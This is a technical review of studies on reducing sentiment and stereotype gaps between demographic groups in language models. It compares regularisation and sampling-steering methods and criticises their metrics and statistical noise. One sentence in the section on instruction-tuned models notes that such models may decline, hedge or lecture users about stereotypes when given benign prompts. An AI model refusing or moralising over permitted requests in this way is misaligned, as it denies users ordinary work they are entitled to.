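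Embedding regularisation can remove more than differences in sentiment, because the activations contain everything the model has taken from the prompt, not just its tone. If the activations are identical after "baker" and "accountant", the model must give "cake" the same probability in both cases, and likewise for "tax". The easiest way to make them identical is to ignore the occupation. The ordinary loss discourages this, since a model that ignores "baker" is worse at predicting articles about bakers, but a large λ can outweigh it. At its limit, the method lets nothing in the text depend on the group, which makes it the kind of constant constraint that Liu and colleagues criticise in *LIDAO*.

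Sentiment regularisation is meant to avoid this. If the classifier extracted only sentiment, the model could keep writing about cakes and taxes as long as the tone was equally cheerful. In practice, the classifier doesn't isolate sentiment completely. The penalty can compare one of its hidden layers instead of its final output, and that layer may still contain information about the topic.

### Results for occupations

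Both models continued the counterfactual prompts described earlier. The texts were up to 50 tokens long. The researchers discarded unfinished sentences and scored the rest with Google's scorer, a trained classifier and a count of positive and negative words. Counting words this way is a useful check because Google's scorer had also supplied the labels for debiasing, and a model could learn to do well on that scorer without becoming fairer in any other sense.

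The 2019 version of the paper gives these results for the news model and occupations:

| Model | λ | Perplexity | Relevant texts | Gap (Google) | Gap (word count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 17.9 | 49.4% | 0.0196 | 0.0309 |
| Embedding regularisation | 10 | 17.8 | 30.9% | 0.0111 | 0.0188 |
| Embedding regularisation | 100 | 18.5 | 28.6% | 0.0098 | 0.0160 |
| Sentiment regularisation | 100 | 17.7 | 38.9% | 0.0130 | 0.0210 |
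| Sentiment regularisation | 1,000 | 17.9 | 32.0% | 0.0107 | 0.0160 |

The gap is the average Wasserstein-1 distance between the scores for two occupations after the same opening. A text counts as relevant here if its similarity to the occupation word exceeds 0.2.

Every debiased model has a smaller gap than the base model, and the reduction is about the same size whether measured by the word count or by Google's scorer. At the highest setting of each method, the gap falls by about half. But the share of relevant texts also falls by more than a third, while perplexity changes by at most 3 percent and improves slightly in two cases.

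The version published in 2020 uses the stricter test of relevance, which compares each text with the whole prompt. On that test, embedding regularisation at λ = 100 reduces the share of relevant texts from 17.9 to 5.9 percent. The share that mention the occupation falls from 9.9 to 1.8 percent. The model had mostly stopped writing about the occupation, but perplexity alone would have shown little harm.

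Huang and colleagues also trained a model with embedding regularisation at λ = 1,000 to show the extreme case. When asked to continue a sentence about a new job as a sheriff, the model wrote that the speaker would be "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart". With the same random seed, its continuation for a designer began with the same words. Only 4.9 percent of this model's texts were relevant, and 1.1 percent mentioned the occupation. These figures are not much lower than those at λ = 100, which suggests that the λ = 100 model already mostly ignored the occupation.

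λ doesn't mean the same thing for the two methods, since they penalise differences between different quantities. It makes more sense to compare models that lost a similar amount of relevance. Sentiment regularisation at 1,000 and embedding regularisation at 10 kept 32.0 and 30.9 percent of texts relevant, and their gaps were 0.0107 and 0.0111. Sentiment regularisation is ahead on both, but so narrowly that another training run could reverse the order. Its real advantage is at λ = 100, where it removes a third of the gap and loses a fifth of the relevant texts. Embedding regularisation has no such mild setting in the table.

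The gaps in the table are also close to what chance would produce. The earlier estimate of a 0.014 chance gap between two samples of 1,000 texts assumes evenly spread scores. If the scores instead form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.17, the chance gap is about 0.010, roughly the smallest gap in the table. So very little of the gap that remains after debiasing may be real, and the methods may have removed more than half of the true gap.

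A second measure is less noisy because it pools all ten openings and measures the distance between each occupation's scores and those of all occupations together. The average distance fell from 0.011 in the base model to 0.004 with embedding regularisation at λ = 100. Assuming the same bell curve, chance would contribute about 0.002, so some differences between occupations probably remained.

### Why perplexity misses the loss

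Huang and colleagues measured perplexity on articles that give a model many clues besides the group word. An article about a sheriff will usually mention police, a county and an arrest, so a model that ignores the word "sheriff" can still predict the article well. But a prompt such as "I met a sheriff, and we" gives no other clue to the topic, so a model that ignores the word loses the topic.

Averaging over tokens also hides the damage. If ignoring group words halved the probability of one token in every hundred and affected no others, perplexity would rise by a factor of $2^{1/100}$, or 0.7 percent, which would take the news model from 17.9 to 18.0. The researchers also ran the test on just the articles that mention the groups, but this helps only partly, because most of the tokens in those articles still have nothing to do with the group word.

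The debiased models had an additional round of training that the base model didn't get. This extra training can also improve perplexity and so hide a drop in relevance to the prompt. The clearest case is the Wikipedia model with embedding regularisation at λ = 10. Its perplexity improved from 21.4 to 20.8 on articles that mention occupations and from 18.9 to 18.5 on the full test set, while the share of relevant texts fell from 58.8 to 36.3 percent.

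The text the models generate, which this kind of perplexity doesn't measure, may also have become less coherent. The paper includes a random sample from each news model for the prompt "You are a designer, and you". The base model continued with "are an ordinary, smart young Twitter fan", the model trained with embedding regularisation with "do ski for every variety set", and the one trained with sentiment regularisation with "may hatch your old lake". Single samples are weak evidence, though, and the debiased models' sentences about accountants were more sensible.

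### Countries and names

Occupations turned out to be the hardest case. The next table uses the 2019 figures for the news model to show how much of the gap each method removed, and what proportion of the relevant texts it lost:

| Method and λ | Occupations: gap | Occupations: relevant texts | Countries: gap | Countries: relevant texts | Names: gap | Names: relevant texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
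| Embedding, 10 | −43% | −37% | −31% | −6% | −22% | −14% |
| Embedding, 100 | −50% | −42% | −46% | −11% | −38% | −34% |
| Sentiment, 100 | −34% | −21% | −25% | +1% | −17% | −4% |
| Sentiment, 1,000 | −45% | −35% | −51% | −11% | −34% | −24% |

For countries, sentiment regularisation at λ = 100 removed a quarter of the gap without any loss of relevance. At λ = 1,000 it removed half the gap but lost about a tenth of the relevant texts, so the model ignoring the country in the prompt can't account for most of that reduction. For occupations, the gap and the relevance fell at much more similar rates, so a good part of the apparent gain may come from the model ignoring the occupation. This may be because an occupation determines more of what a sentence is about than a country does, but the experiment doesn't test that.

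According to a rule of thumb in the 2019 version of the paper, a drop in relevance of more than about 20 percent from the base model is a sign of irrelevant text. If that means a relative drop, all four occupation models exceed it and none of the country models do. Yet the abstract of the published version reports as a general result that the methods keep "comparable levels of perplexity and semantic similarity", which fairly describes the results for countries but not for occupations.

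Names are a weaker test because sentiment barely differed between men's and women's names before debiasing. The distance between their scores was only 0.009 in the news model and 0.006 in the Wikipedia model. In the Wikipedia model, sentiment regularisation at λ = 100 increased the distance slightly to 0.007 by Google's scorer but reduced it by about half by the word count. With gaps this small, the choice of scorer can determine whether debiasing seems to have worked.

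A larger λ didn't always produce a smaller gap. For countries in the Wikipedia model, embedding regularisation left a gap of 0.0064 at λ = 1 and 0.0072 at λ = 10. The base model's gap was only 0.0108, about half the news model's, so there was less to remove and noise mattered more.

### Did any group get kinder text?

Huang and colleagues don't report the mean or spread of sentiment scores before and after debiasing in the main results or the appendices, so their results can't distinguish repair from levelling down or flattening. For example, the gap fell from 0.0196 to 0.0098, which is exactly what would happen if every score moved halfway towards neutral, because the part of the gap due to chance would also halve.

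The training method gives some grounds for guessing how each group's sentiment would change. The fairness loss compares one group with another and doesn't reward positive text, so it doesn't favour raising the worse-treated group over lowering the better-treated one. A model that ignores the occupation will write as if the prompt had named no particular job, and its tone will probably be close to the average over all jobs. Texts about bakers would then become gloomier and texts about accountants more cheerful. This would level down some groups and improve others, much as the smallest possible change does in the theoretical two-group example.

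Flattening is harder to assess. The sentiment regularisation penalty would be at its minimum if the classifier gave the same output for every text. The ordinary loss discourages this, because the model still has to predict news articles that contain both good and bad news. Which effect is stronger at a given λ has to be measured, and the means and standard deviations of the existing scores would have largely answered that question. They would not have shown whether the tone still responded to events, because the occupation prompts describe hardly any.

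### Later studies

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on DeepMind's Gopher model, reused the country and occupation terms and the pooled measure of the gap to compare models of different sizes, not to test debiasing. It found no strong correlation between a model's size and the sentiment of its text. It also plotted the mean sentiment for each group, which the earlier experiment did not report, and found that trends in those means were slightly less noisy with more prompt templates and fewer samples from each. This is a reason for caution about the 2019 results, which rest on very many samples from only ten templates per category.

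Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, tested a method similar to embedding regularisation and measured regard as well as sentiment. They used a second network rather than comparing pairs of prompts. This network learned to guess from BERT's activations whether a sentence was about a man or a woman, while BERT learned to predict missing words in online biographies and to make that guess as hard as possible. The researchers then had BERT complete the BOLD prompts about men and women.

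They also included a control that Huang and colleagues lacked, a copy of BERT with the same kind of extra training but no debiasing. The table shows z-scores for the difference between men and women in the share of texts with each property. A z-score is the difference divided by its sampling error, and values above 1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Texts from | Perplexity | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Negative regard | Positive regard |
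|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 14.07 | 2.81 | 5.43 | 1.43 | 4.20 |
| Extra training only | 9.72 | 3.30 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 4.34 |
| Debiased, λ = 1 | 9.78 | 0.95 | 3.02 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Debiased, λ = 3 | 9.96 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Wikipedia | – | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 3.04 |

Extra training accounts for all of the debiased model's improvement in perplexity over the original BERT, which was more than 4 points. Compared with a control that had extra training but no debiasing, debiasing made perplexity very slightly worse. Extra training alone also halved the z-score for positive sentiment. The model with λ = 1 did better than the control on negative sentiment and positive regard but worse on the other two measures. The model with λ = 3 did better on all four, but it had also trained on 50% more text, so the larger λ may not be the only reason.

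Some of the reduction that Huang and colleagues found in the earlier experiment could also have come from the additional training rather than the penalty. Additional training can't explain all of it, because in the news model a larger λ gave a smaller gap for all three kinds of group. A similar control would have shown how much of the reduction came from the additional training and how much the penalty itself affected perplexity.

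The adversarial study leaves relevance largely untested. Its only measure of content is BLEU, which counts word sequences that the generated texts share with real Wikipedia sentences. The debiased models scored 0.94, against 0.90 for the control. Scores that high would normally mean near-verbatim copying, so the study probably compared each text with many Wikipedia sentences at once. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether a text stayed on the topic of its prompt.

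The z-scores can also fall because a method flattens sentiment for both groups. Suppose 16 percent of 1,000 texts about men and 12 percent of 1,000 texts about women are negative, which gives a z-score of 2.6. If a method makes three quarters of those negative texts neutral for both groups, the shares fall to 4 and 3 percent and the z-score falls to 1.2. The difference is no longer significant, but a text about a man is still a third more likely to be negative than a text about a woman. Ernst and colleagues report the z-scores without the underlying shares, so their results could reflect fairer treatment, blander text or both.

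## Comparisons of methods that steer the sampling

Retraining a large model with a fairness penalty is expensive, and developers would have to repeat it for every new model. Between 2020 and 2024, many researchers therefore worked on methods that leave the trained model unchanged and adjust the probabilities of the next word as it generates text. They tested these methods mostly on GPT-2, and later on OPT and Falcon, two models with about seven billion parameters. All three models are obsolete, so the results are a poor guide to current systems, but they are still useful because they compare several methods on the same model and prompts.

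### How each method changes the next word

In 2020 Sheng and colleagues, who had introduced regard the year before, proposed putting a trigger phrase in front of every prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged. A search program tries many short strings of tokens and keeps one that makes sentences with positive or neutral regard more probable and sentences with negative regard less probable, whichever group they mention. The phrase need not make sense to a reader. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the search takes several hours and that the phrases do not work reliably across different prompts.

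Self-Debias relies on what the model already knows about biased writing. At each step the model predicts the next word twice, once from the ordinary prompt and once with a sentence in front of it such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". If that sentence makes a word more likely, the method reduces the word's probability:

$$\tilde p(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{-\lambda \max(0,\; p_b(w) - p(w))}$$

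Here $p(w)$ is the word's ordinary probability, $p_b(w)$ is its probability after the added sentence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the added sentence raises an insult's probability from 0.05 to 0.10. With λ = 60, the value Yang and colleagues used for gender, the insult's weight falls by a factor of about 20. But the weight of a harmless word that goes from 0.30 to 0.35 falls by the same factor, because the penalty depends on the absolute increase. Common words can therefore be suppressed even if they have little to do with discrimination.

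A-INLP removes information about the group by nullspace projection. Before each word, the network summarises the text so far as a vector $h$, and it gives high probability to words whose own vectors point in a similar direction. Researchers train a simple classifier to guess the gender from $h$, find the direction $u$ that the classifier relies on (a vector of length 1), and subtract that component:

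$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

A-INLP repeats the projection with new classifiers because one direction rarely holds all the information. Applied in full, the projection would make "her" no more likely than "his" after "My sister lost", so A-INLP mixes the new probabilities with the original ones, in proportions that can change from word to word.

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts push every text towards a chosen tone. PPLM attaches a small sentiment classifier to the network's activations. At each step it slightly changes the activations to make the classifier's output more positive, then recomputes the word probabilities. It then combines the new and old probabilities as $p_{\text{new}}^{\gamma}\, p_{\text{old}}^{1-\gamma}$, where a γ near 1 favors the new ones.

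GeDi uses a second, smaller language model that can write in either a positive or a negative tone. Suppose this model gives "laughed" a probability of 0.3 in positive text and 0.1 in negative text. If both tones were equally likely up to that point, Bayes' rule gives a 75 percent chance that a text continuing with "laughed" is positive. GeDi multiplies the large model's probability for "laughed" by 0.75 raised to some power, and a higher power steers the text more strongly toward a positive tone.

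DExperts uses two extra models, one trained on text with the desired tone and one on text with the opposite tone. It multiplies each word's probability by the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, raised to a power α. With α = 2, a word that is three times as likely under the first model as under the second gets nine times the weight.

Yang and colleagues' method, UDDIA, derives a direction for each gender from a list of gendered words and estimates how far the model's predictions lean towards one gender. It adjusts a small set of constants in the network, so that the next word depends less on gender, only if the lean exceeds a threshold. LIDAO uses much of the same method but, following its theorem, reduces each word's dependence on either tone or gender, not both.

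| Method | What it acts on | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase | Regard, for all groups | Every word, through the prompt |
| Self-Debias | Words the added sentence makes likelier | Only those words |
| A-INLP | Group information | Every word, with varying strength |
| PPLM, GeDi, DExperts | Tone | Every word |
| UDDIA, debiasing only | Group information | Steps above a threshold |
| LIDAO | Tone or group information | Every word, but only one of the two |

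Liu and colleagues describe UDDIA as removing both tone and group information at every step. That description is more accurate for the version that also reduces toxic language than for the version that only debiases, which leaves tone unchanged and skips most harmless steps.

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts don't take demographic group into account. They may close a gap between groups by accident, for instance by making nearly every text positive, but they most likely shift the sentiment of every group's text in the same way.

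### Four methods on GPT-2

Yang and colleagues compared four of the methods on the smallest GPT-2 model. For gender, they generated 100 continuations for each of 20 simple prompts, such as "The woman was known for", and ten for each of 1,000 prompts adapted from BOLD, which were more varied. They measured the difference between men and women for negative, neutral and positive sentiment separately, then averaged the three differences. The table gives the mean over both sets of prompts.

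| Model | Sentiment gap | Perplexity | LM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.84 | 11.35 | 68.85 |
| Trigger phrase | 2.71 | 10.63 | 64.81 |
| Self-Debias | 2.26 | 18.60 | 49.15 |
| A-INLP | 1.77 | 18.40 | 68.74 |
| UDDIA | 1.45 | 12.66 | 71.75 |

A larger GPT-2 model measures the perplexity of the generated text. The LM score comes from StereoSet, whose test items each offer a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion. For "our housekeeper is", these might be "Mexican", "American" and "computer". The score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful completion above the unrelated one, so random guessing gives about 50.

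UDDIA clearly does best on these averages. It halves the gap and raises perplexity by only 12 percent, whereas Self-Debias and A-INLP reduce the gap less and raise perplexity by more than 60 percent. Human raters also judged A-INLP's text much less fluent than UDDIA's. Yang and colleagues blame Self-Debias and A-INLP's direct changes to word probabilities, which don't take enough account of the context.

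The lead comes entirely from the 20 simple prompts:

| Model | Gender, simple | Gender, varied | Race, simple | Race, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.89 | 2.79 | 10.24 | 5.70 |
| Trigger phrase | 3.57 | 1.85 | 4.54 | 2.20 |
| Self-Debias | 2.66 | 1.86 | 17.31 | 4.50 |
| A-INLP | 1.61 | 1.93 | 8.78 | 6.74 |
| UDDIA | 0.79 | 2.10 | 6.39 | 4.82 |

On the varied gender prompts, UDDIA leaves the largest gap of the four methods. For race, trigger phrases do best on both prompt sets, while Self-Debias widens the gap on the simple prompts by seven points. Five repeated runs on those simple prompts differed by only about one point, so the increase is not due to random variation in sampling. A method's rank therefore depends heavily on the group and the prompts, and a single average over gender prompts does not show this.

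Chance also affects the simple gender prompts, which give only 1,000 texts per sex. If the texts were split evenly among the three sentiment categories, a model that treated men and women identically would still show an average gap of about 1.7, or less if most texts were neutral. UDDIA's gap of 0.79 is therefore about as low as even an unbiased model could be expected to score, and its true gap could be at or near zero. With the 5,000 varied texts per sex, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.75, so some of UDDIA's gap of 2.10 is probably real.

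Yang and colleagues' tests of UDDIA's design also suggest how noisy the measurements are. Adjusting the constants in all 12 layers of the network left a gap of 0.79 on the simple prompts, adjusting six layers left 0.04, and adjusting three left 2.05. Adjusting only some of the constants in all 12 layers left 4.37, worse than no debiasing. There is no obvious reason for the true effect to vary so irregularly.

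The study reports only differences in sentiment, not how positive the text was for each sex. We therefore can't tell whether the differences shrank because text about the less favoured sex became more positive or because text about the other sex became less positive. Moving texts about both sexes into the neutral category could also have shrunk all three differences.

### Why two studies disagree about Self-Debias

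The poor fluency of Self-Debias in that comparison conflicts with an earlier survey. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested five methods and concluded that Self-Debias was the strongest and did minimal harm to language modelling. These are their results for gender on the smallest GPT-2:

| Model | Stereotype score | Perplexity | LM score |
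|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 62.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| Training on gender-swapped text | 64.0 | 35.3 | 90.4 |
| Training with more dropout | 63.4 | 37.4 | 90.4 |
| Nullspace projection | 60.2 | 42.5 | 91.6 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 31.9 | 89.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 65.5 | 87.4 |

The stereotype score is the percentage of StereoSet items for which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. SentenceDebias subtracts a gender direction from the activations, much as nullspace projection does.

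Self-Debias raised perplexity by 6 percent in Meade and colleagues' test and by 64 percent in Yang and colleagues', although both teams used the same model and the same sentence about gender discrimination. Meade and colleagues measured how well the debiased model predicts human-written Wikipedia articles, while Yang and colleagues measured how well another model predicts the debiased model's own writing. Most words in a Wikipedia article have nothing to do with gender, so the added sentence probably changes their probabilities little and Self-Debias leaves them unchanged. Huang and colleagues' perplexity tests had the same weakness.

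A second experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that sampling conditions also matter. They ran the methods on a larger GPT-2 with 175 pairs of prompts from web pages, each pair differing only in a gendered word. Self-Debias raised the perplexity of the generated text only from 24.6 to 28.1. They sampled at a temperature of 1, whereas the main comparison used 0.7. At the lower temperature the base model's text is very predictable, so a method that penalises some of the most likely words has more room to raise perplexity. The experiment also used a larger model and longer prompts, so temperature may not be the whole explanation. A-INLP, by contrast, more than tripled perplexity, to 87, possibly because its projection did not carry over to the new prompts.

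The LM scores are harder to reconcile. Even GPT-2 without debiasing scores 91 in Meade and colleagues' study and 69 in Yang and colleagues' study. Meade and colleagues used only the StereoSet items in which the model fills in a word. Yang and colleagues averaged the stereotype scores of those items and a second set, in which the model chooses a following sentence, and presumably averaged the LM scores the same way. If both teams had scored the shared items alike, GPT-2 would have to score 47 on the second set and Self-Debias only 9. A score that far below guessing is hard to believe, so the teams probably also differed in how they implemented the test or the method.

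In the survey, Self-Debias also did more harm than its low perplexity suggests. It lowered the LM score by 1.9 points, more than any other method except SentenceDebias. Nullspace projection raised perplexity by 41 percent but slightly improved the LM score, so neither measure alone reliably shows how much a method damages the model.

Meade and colleagues also point out that a method can appear to remove stereotypes simply by making the model worse, because a model that chooses completions at random has a perfect stereotype score of 50. The race results from Yang and colleagues look very much like an example. Self-Debias had the best stereotype result of all the methods, 94.9 out of 100, but its LM score was 50.8, about what guessing would give. StereoSet's usual combined score guards against this by multiplying the stereotype result by the LM score. Yang and colleagues left out the multiplication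 because they reported the LM score separately. On the simple race prompts, Self-Debias had the widest sentiment gap in the study.

### LIDAO's comparison on three models

Liu and colleagues used the same 175 pairs of web prompts, partly because these tend to draw out toxic and biased text. One prompt begins "Instead, these men watched the man they say humiliated". GPT-2 wrote ten continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and OPT and Falcon each wrote five. The researchers grouped the texts by whether male or female words were more common in the continuation. The gap is the difference in mean sentiment between the two groups, multiplied by 100.

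| Method | GPT-2: mean | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: perplexity | OPT: mean | OPT: gap | OPT: perplexity | Falcon: mean | Falcon: gap | Falcon: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 4.41 | 22.2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 23.6 | 0.41 | 6.39 | 27.4 |
| GeDi | 0.64 | 4.99 | 48.1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DExperts | 0.37 | 1.42 | 16.0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| PPLM | 0.38 | 1.38 | 34.1 | 0.40 | 4.80 | 49.1 | 0.46 | 2.12 | 70.2 |
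| UDDIA | 0.41 | 2.77 | 32.3 | 0.39 | 5.40 | 62.8 | 0.47 | 4.54 | 29.0 |
| LIDAO | 0.40 | 0.32 | 27.5 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 40.2 | 0.41 | 2.96 | 30.9 |
| Extended LIDAO | 0.40 | 0.21 | 28.3 | 0.39 | 2.40 | 38.7 | 0.44 | 2.74 | 30.5 |

GeDi is the clearest example of a method that raises sentiment across groups without closing the gap between them. It nearly doubled the mean sentiment of GPT-2's texts but left the gap at about five points, and it more than doubled perplexity. The study didn't measure whether the more positive texts were still relevant to their prompts, and a cheerful continuation may well be a poor fit for a sentence about a humiliation.

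The study doesn't give means for each sex, but they can be estimated from the overall mean and the gap if there were equal numbers of male and female texts. For GPT-2, the two means would be about 0.38 and 0.34 before debiasing. GeDi would raise them to 0.66 and 0.61, and LIDAO to about 0.40 each. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that LIDAO closed the gap on GPT-2 by raising scores for texts about the worse-treated sex by about 0.06, while scores for the other texts also rose slightly. On Falcon, the overall mean stayed at 0.41 while the gap shrank, so about half of the reduction would have come from lower scores for texts about the better-treated sex.

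LIDAO's advantage is less clear in fluency than in the gap. It raised perplexity by 24 percent on GPT-2, less than PPLM or UDDIA did, but by 70 percent on OPT. DExperts had a gap of 1.42 and a lower perplexity than the base model, though the lower perplexity could mean either better or duller prose. Liu and colleagues also discarded every text with a perplexity above 200 before computing the averages. This favors methods that produce a lot of badly broken text, and they don't report how many texts each method lost.

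The studies also disagree about UDDIA's fluency. On the same prompts and the same large GPT-2, Yang and colleagues found that the combined version of UDDIA slightly lowered perplexity, from 24.6 to 22.7, while Liu and colleagues found an increase of almost half. One likely reason is that the original UDDIA regenerates any text whose perplexity is too high, using a weaker intervention. Liu and colleagues left this step out because they saw little benefit from it. The step selects texts for low perplexity, so the average perplexity that Yang and colleagues report is not an independent test of fluency.

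### How much of the ranking is noise

The sentiment scores in this comparison have a standard deviation of about 0.45. GPT-2 wrote at most 3,500 texts per method, or 1,750 per sex, so the standard error of a gap, in the table's units, is

$$100 \times 0.45 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{1750} + \frac{1}{1750}} \approx 1.5$$

For OPT and Falcon, with half as many texts, the estimated error is about 2.1. The real errors are probably larger, because continuations without gendered words don't count towards either sex, and ten continuations of one prompt are less informative than ten texts from different prompts.

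GPT-2's original gap of 4.41 is about three standard errors from zero and probably real. OPT's gap of 0.98 is well within the noise, so OPT may have had no gap to fix. Comparing two methods is harder because both gaps have errors, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 on GPT-2 and 3.0 on the other models. LIDAO's improvement over the base GPT-2 is 4.1 points, or 1.9 standard errors if the same sex was ahead both times, which is suggestive but just short of the usual threshold for significance. Its lead over DExperts and PPLM is only about one point, too small to distinguish from noise with samples of this size. A study would need about 65,000 texts per method, nearly 20 times as many, to detect a true difference of one point between two methods.

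Some of LIDAO's measured gaps are smaller than even an unbiased model would usually get. With a standard error of 2.1, an unbiased OPT would have a measured gap of 0.03 or less only about once in 90 tries. LIDAO may well have reduced bias, but a gap that small is also partly due to chance.

LIDAO can reduce either the smaller of its two estimates or their product, and the main table reports whichever version did better on each model, which made a lucky result more likely. On GPT-2, the product version left a gap of 2.96, and its extended form left a gap of 5.12, larger than the base model's. However, Liu and colleagues tuned the shared settings for UDDIA and reused them for LIDAO, which should have favored UDDIA.

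A repeat of the analysis included the prompt when deciding which sex a text was about, which is closer to how studies normally use counterfactual prompts. GPT-2's gap was 1.90 and LIDAO's was 2.11. The extended version of LIDAO, which encourages the model to mention the gender again, had a gap of 0.46. The theory predicts this pattern, because LIDAO's guarantee covers only groups that the continuation mentions. But all three gaps are small enough relative to their errors that chance could also have produced the pattern.

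Changes in overall tone are much easier to measure because the calculation uses all the texts at once and doesn't subtract one sex's score from the other's. For GPT-2, the standard error of a change in the mean is about one point on the same scale. GeDi's increase of 28 points is far too large to be sampling error, and so is LIDAO's increase of ten points on OPT, where the standard error is about 1.5. Every method raised the mean on OPT by six to ten points. The best-supported finding in the table is therefore that several methods, including some designed to close gaps, made text more positive overall.

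The standard deviations look like evidence that the methods preserved emotional range, since they hardly change. GPT-2's is 0.44 without debiasing and 0.44 with GeDi. But this is almost unavoidable with a scorer that gives nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. If a share $m$ of texts scores 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is $m$ and the standard deviation must be

$$\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

This formula gives 0.48 for both $m$ = 0.36 and $m$ = 0.64, only slightly above the reported 0.44. The mean therefore almost entirely determines the standard deviation, which adds very little information. If a method turned every ecstatic text into a mildly pleasant one and every furious text into a mildly unpleasant one, the scores could stay near 1 and 0, leaving the standard deviation unchanged. This kind of scorer can detect flattening only if texts switch between positive and negative.

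### Counting the groups above average

Most of these comparisons concern men and women, but Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, tested five families of models on prompts covering 12 demographic categories, including age, disability, religion and nationality. They also compared three ways of reducing bias and toxicity: instructions in the prompt, Self-Debias and trigger phrases. The results varied with the model and the test. For example, Self-Debias generally reduced bias on the BOLD prompts but worked better for GPT-2 than for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta.

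To check the quality of the writing, Esiobu and colleagues had the models continue passages from Wikipedia and measured the perplexity of the continuations with a version of GPT-3. This is a reasonable test of general fluency, but few Wikipedia passages resemble the prompts in the bias tests. The methods are likely to interfere most when a prompt names a group, so damage to the text written in response to such prompts could go unnoticed.

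Their measure of bias, BiasScore, is the percentage of subgroups whose rate of texts that are toxic or show negative regard might be above the background rate, so it also differs from a group gap. The background rate is the share of such texts among all the model's texts on a set of prompts. A subgroup counts if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate exceeds the background rate. Lower scores are supposed to be better.

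This measure can rise when a method helps everyone. Suppose a test covers six groups, and ignore the confidence intervals for simplicity:

| | Negative texts about each group | Background rate | Groups above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50%, 45%, 40%, 25%, 20%, 15% | 32.5% | 3 of 6 |
| After | 25%, 22%, 21%, 21%, 15%, 10% | 19% | 4 of 6 |

In this invented example, every group gets fewer negative texts, and the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups falls from 35 points to 15. But the share of groups above the background rate rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the background rate falls more than the fourth group's rate.

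The confidence intervals make this worse. If a model wrote negatively about every group at the same rate, nearly all the intervals would extend above the background, and the BiasScore would be close to 100 percent. A method that made treatment more equal could therefore get a worse BiasScore, unless it eliminated negative texts altogether. Esiobu and colleagues recommend also tracking the rate for the worst-treated subgroup. In the example, that rate fell from 50 to 25 percent, which reflects the change much better than the BiasScore does.

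The BiasScore is also coarse on the original regard prompts. All the published values are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the test has only six subgroups and that a single subgroup crossing the threshold changes the score by 17 points. The scores for the five sizes of BLOOM, from smallest to largest, are 33, 33, 50, 83 and 33 percent, so a 17-point change after debiasing would be no larger than the differences between some neighboring sizes.

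## Debiasing studies on instruction-tuned models

Most people now use instruction-tuned language models. After learning to predict text, such a model trains further on requests paired with good replies, so it answers a question instead of continuing it. This makes one kind of debiasing very easy, because a user can tell the model to avoid stereotypes. Instruction tuning also creates new ways for quality to suffer. GPT-2 nearly always continues a prompt such as "My friend is a baker, and we", but an instruction-tuned model can decline, hedge or lecture the user about stereotypes.

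Instruction tuning alone doesn't remove much bias. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting* with WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, where the model has to say which occupation the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the absolute difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female, averaged over 40 occupations. Instruction tuning reduced it from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B. The pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed, with correlations between the models before and after tuning of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

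Whether removing the remaining bias lowers text quality depends heavily on how a study measures quality. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 still debias older base models such as GPT-2, and most of the instruction-tuned models they include are well behind current systems, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

### Coherence as a choice between sentences

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tests four debiasing methods on ten models, three of them instruction-tuned or chat models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B). Two of the methods subtract a bias direction from the activations, one in a single layer and the other in the last five layers. The third, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds a prompt instruction to avoid stereotypes.

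Chand and colleagues measured the results with the part of StereoSet in which a model chooses a following sentence. After "My neighbor is Hispanic," the options are "He doesn't speak English," "He went to college and is a teacher" and "Dogs have funny tails." The language-modelling score (LMS), called the LM score in the earlier comparisons, here counts an item as a success if at least one of the two meaningful sentences is more probable than the unrelated one. The paper calls this coherence, but the sentence about dogs is fluent, so a low score indicates a loss of relevance more than a loss of fluency.

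The combined score, ICAT, multiplies the LMS by a factor that is 1 when the stereotype score (SS) is 50 and falls to 0 when the model always prefers the stereotype or always rejects it:

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

A lower stereotype score can therefore make up for a loss of coherence. A model with an LMS of 90 and a stereotype score of 65 has an ICAT of 63. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 60, the LMS can drop to 79 before the ICAT gets worse. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on text with the gendered words swapped. Its LMS fell from 77.5 to 69.6, yet its ICAT rose from 57.0 to 59.4.

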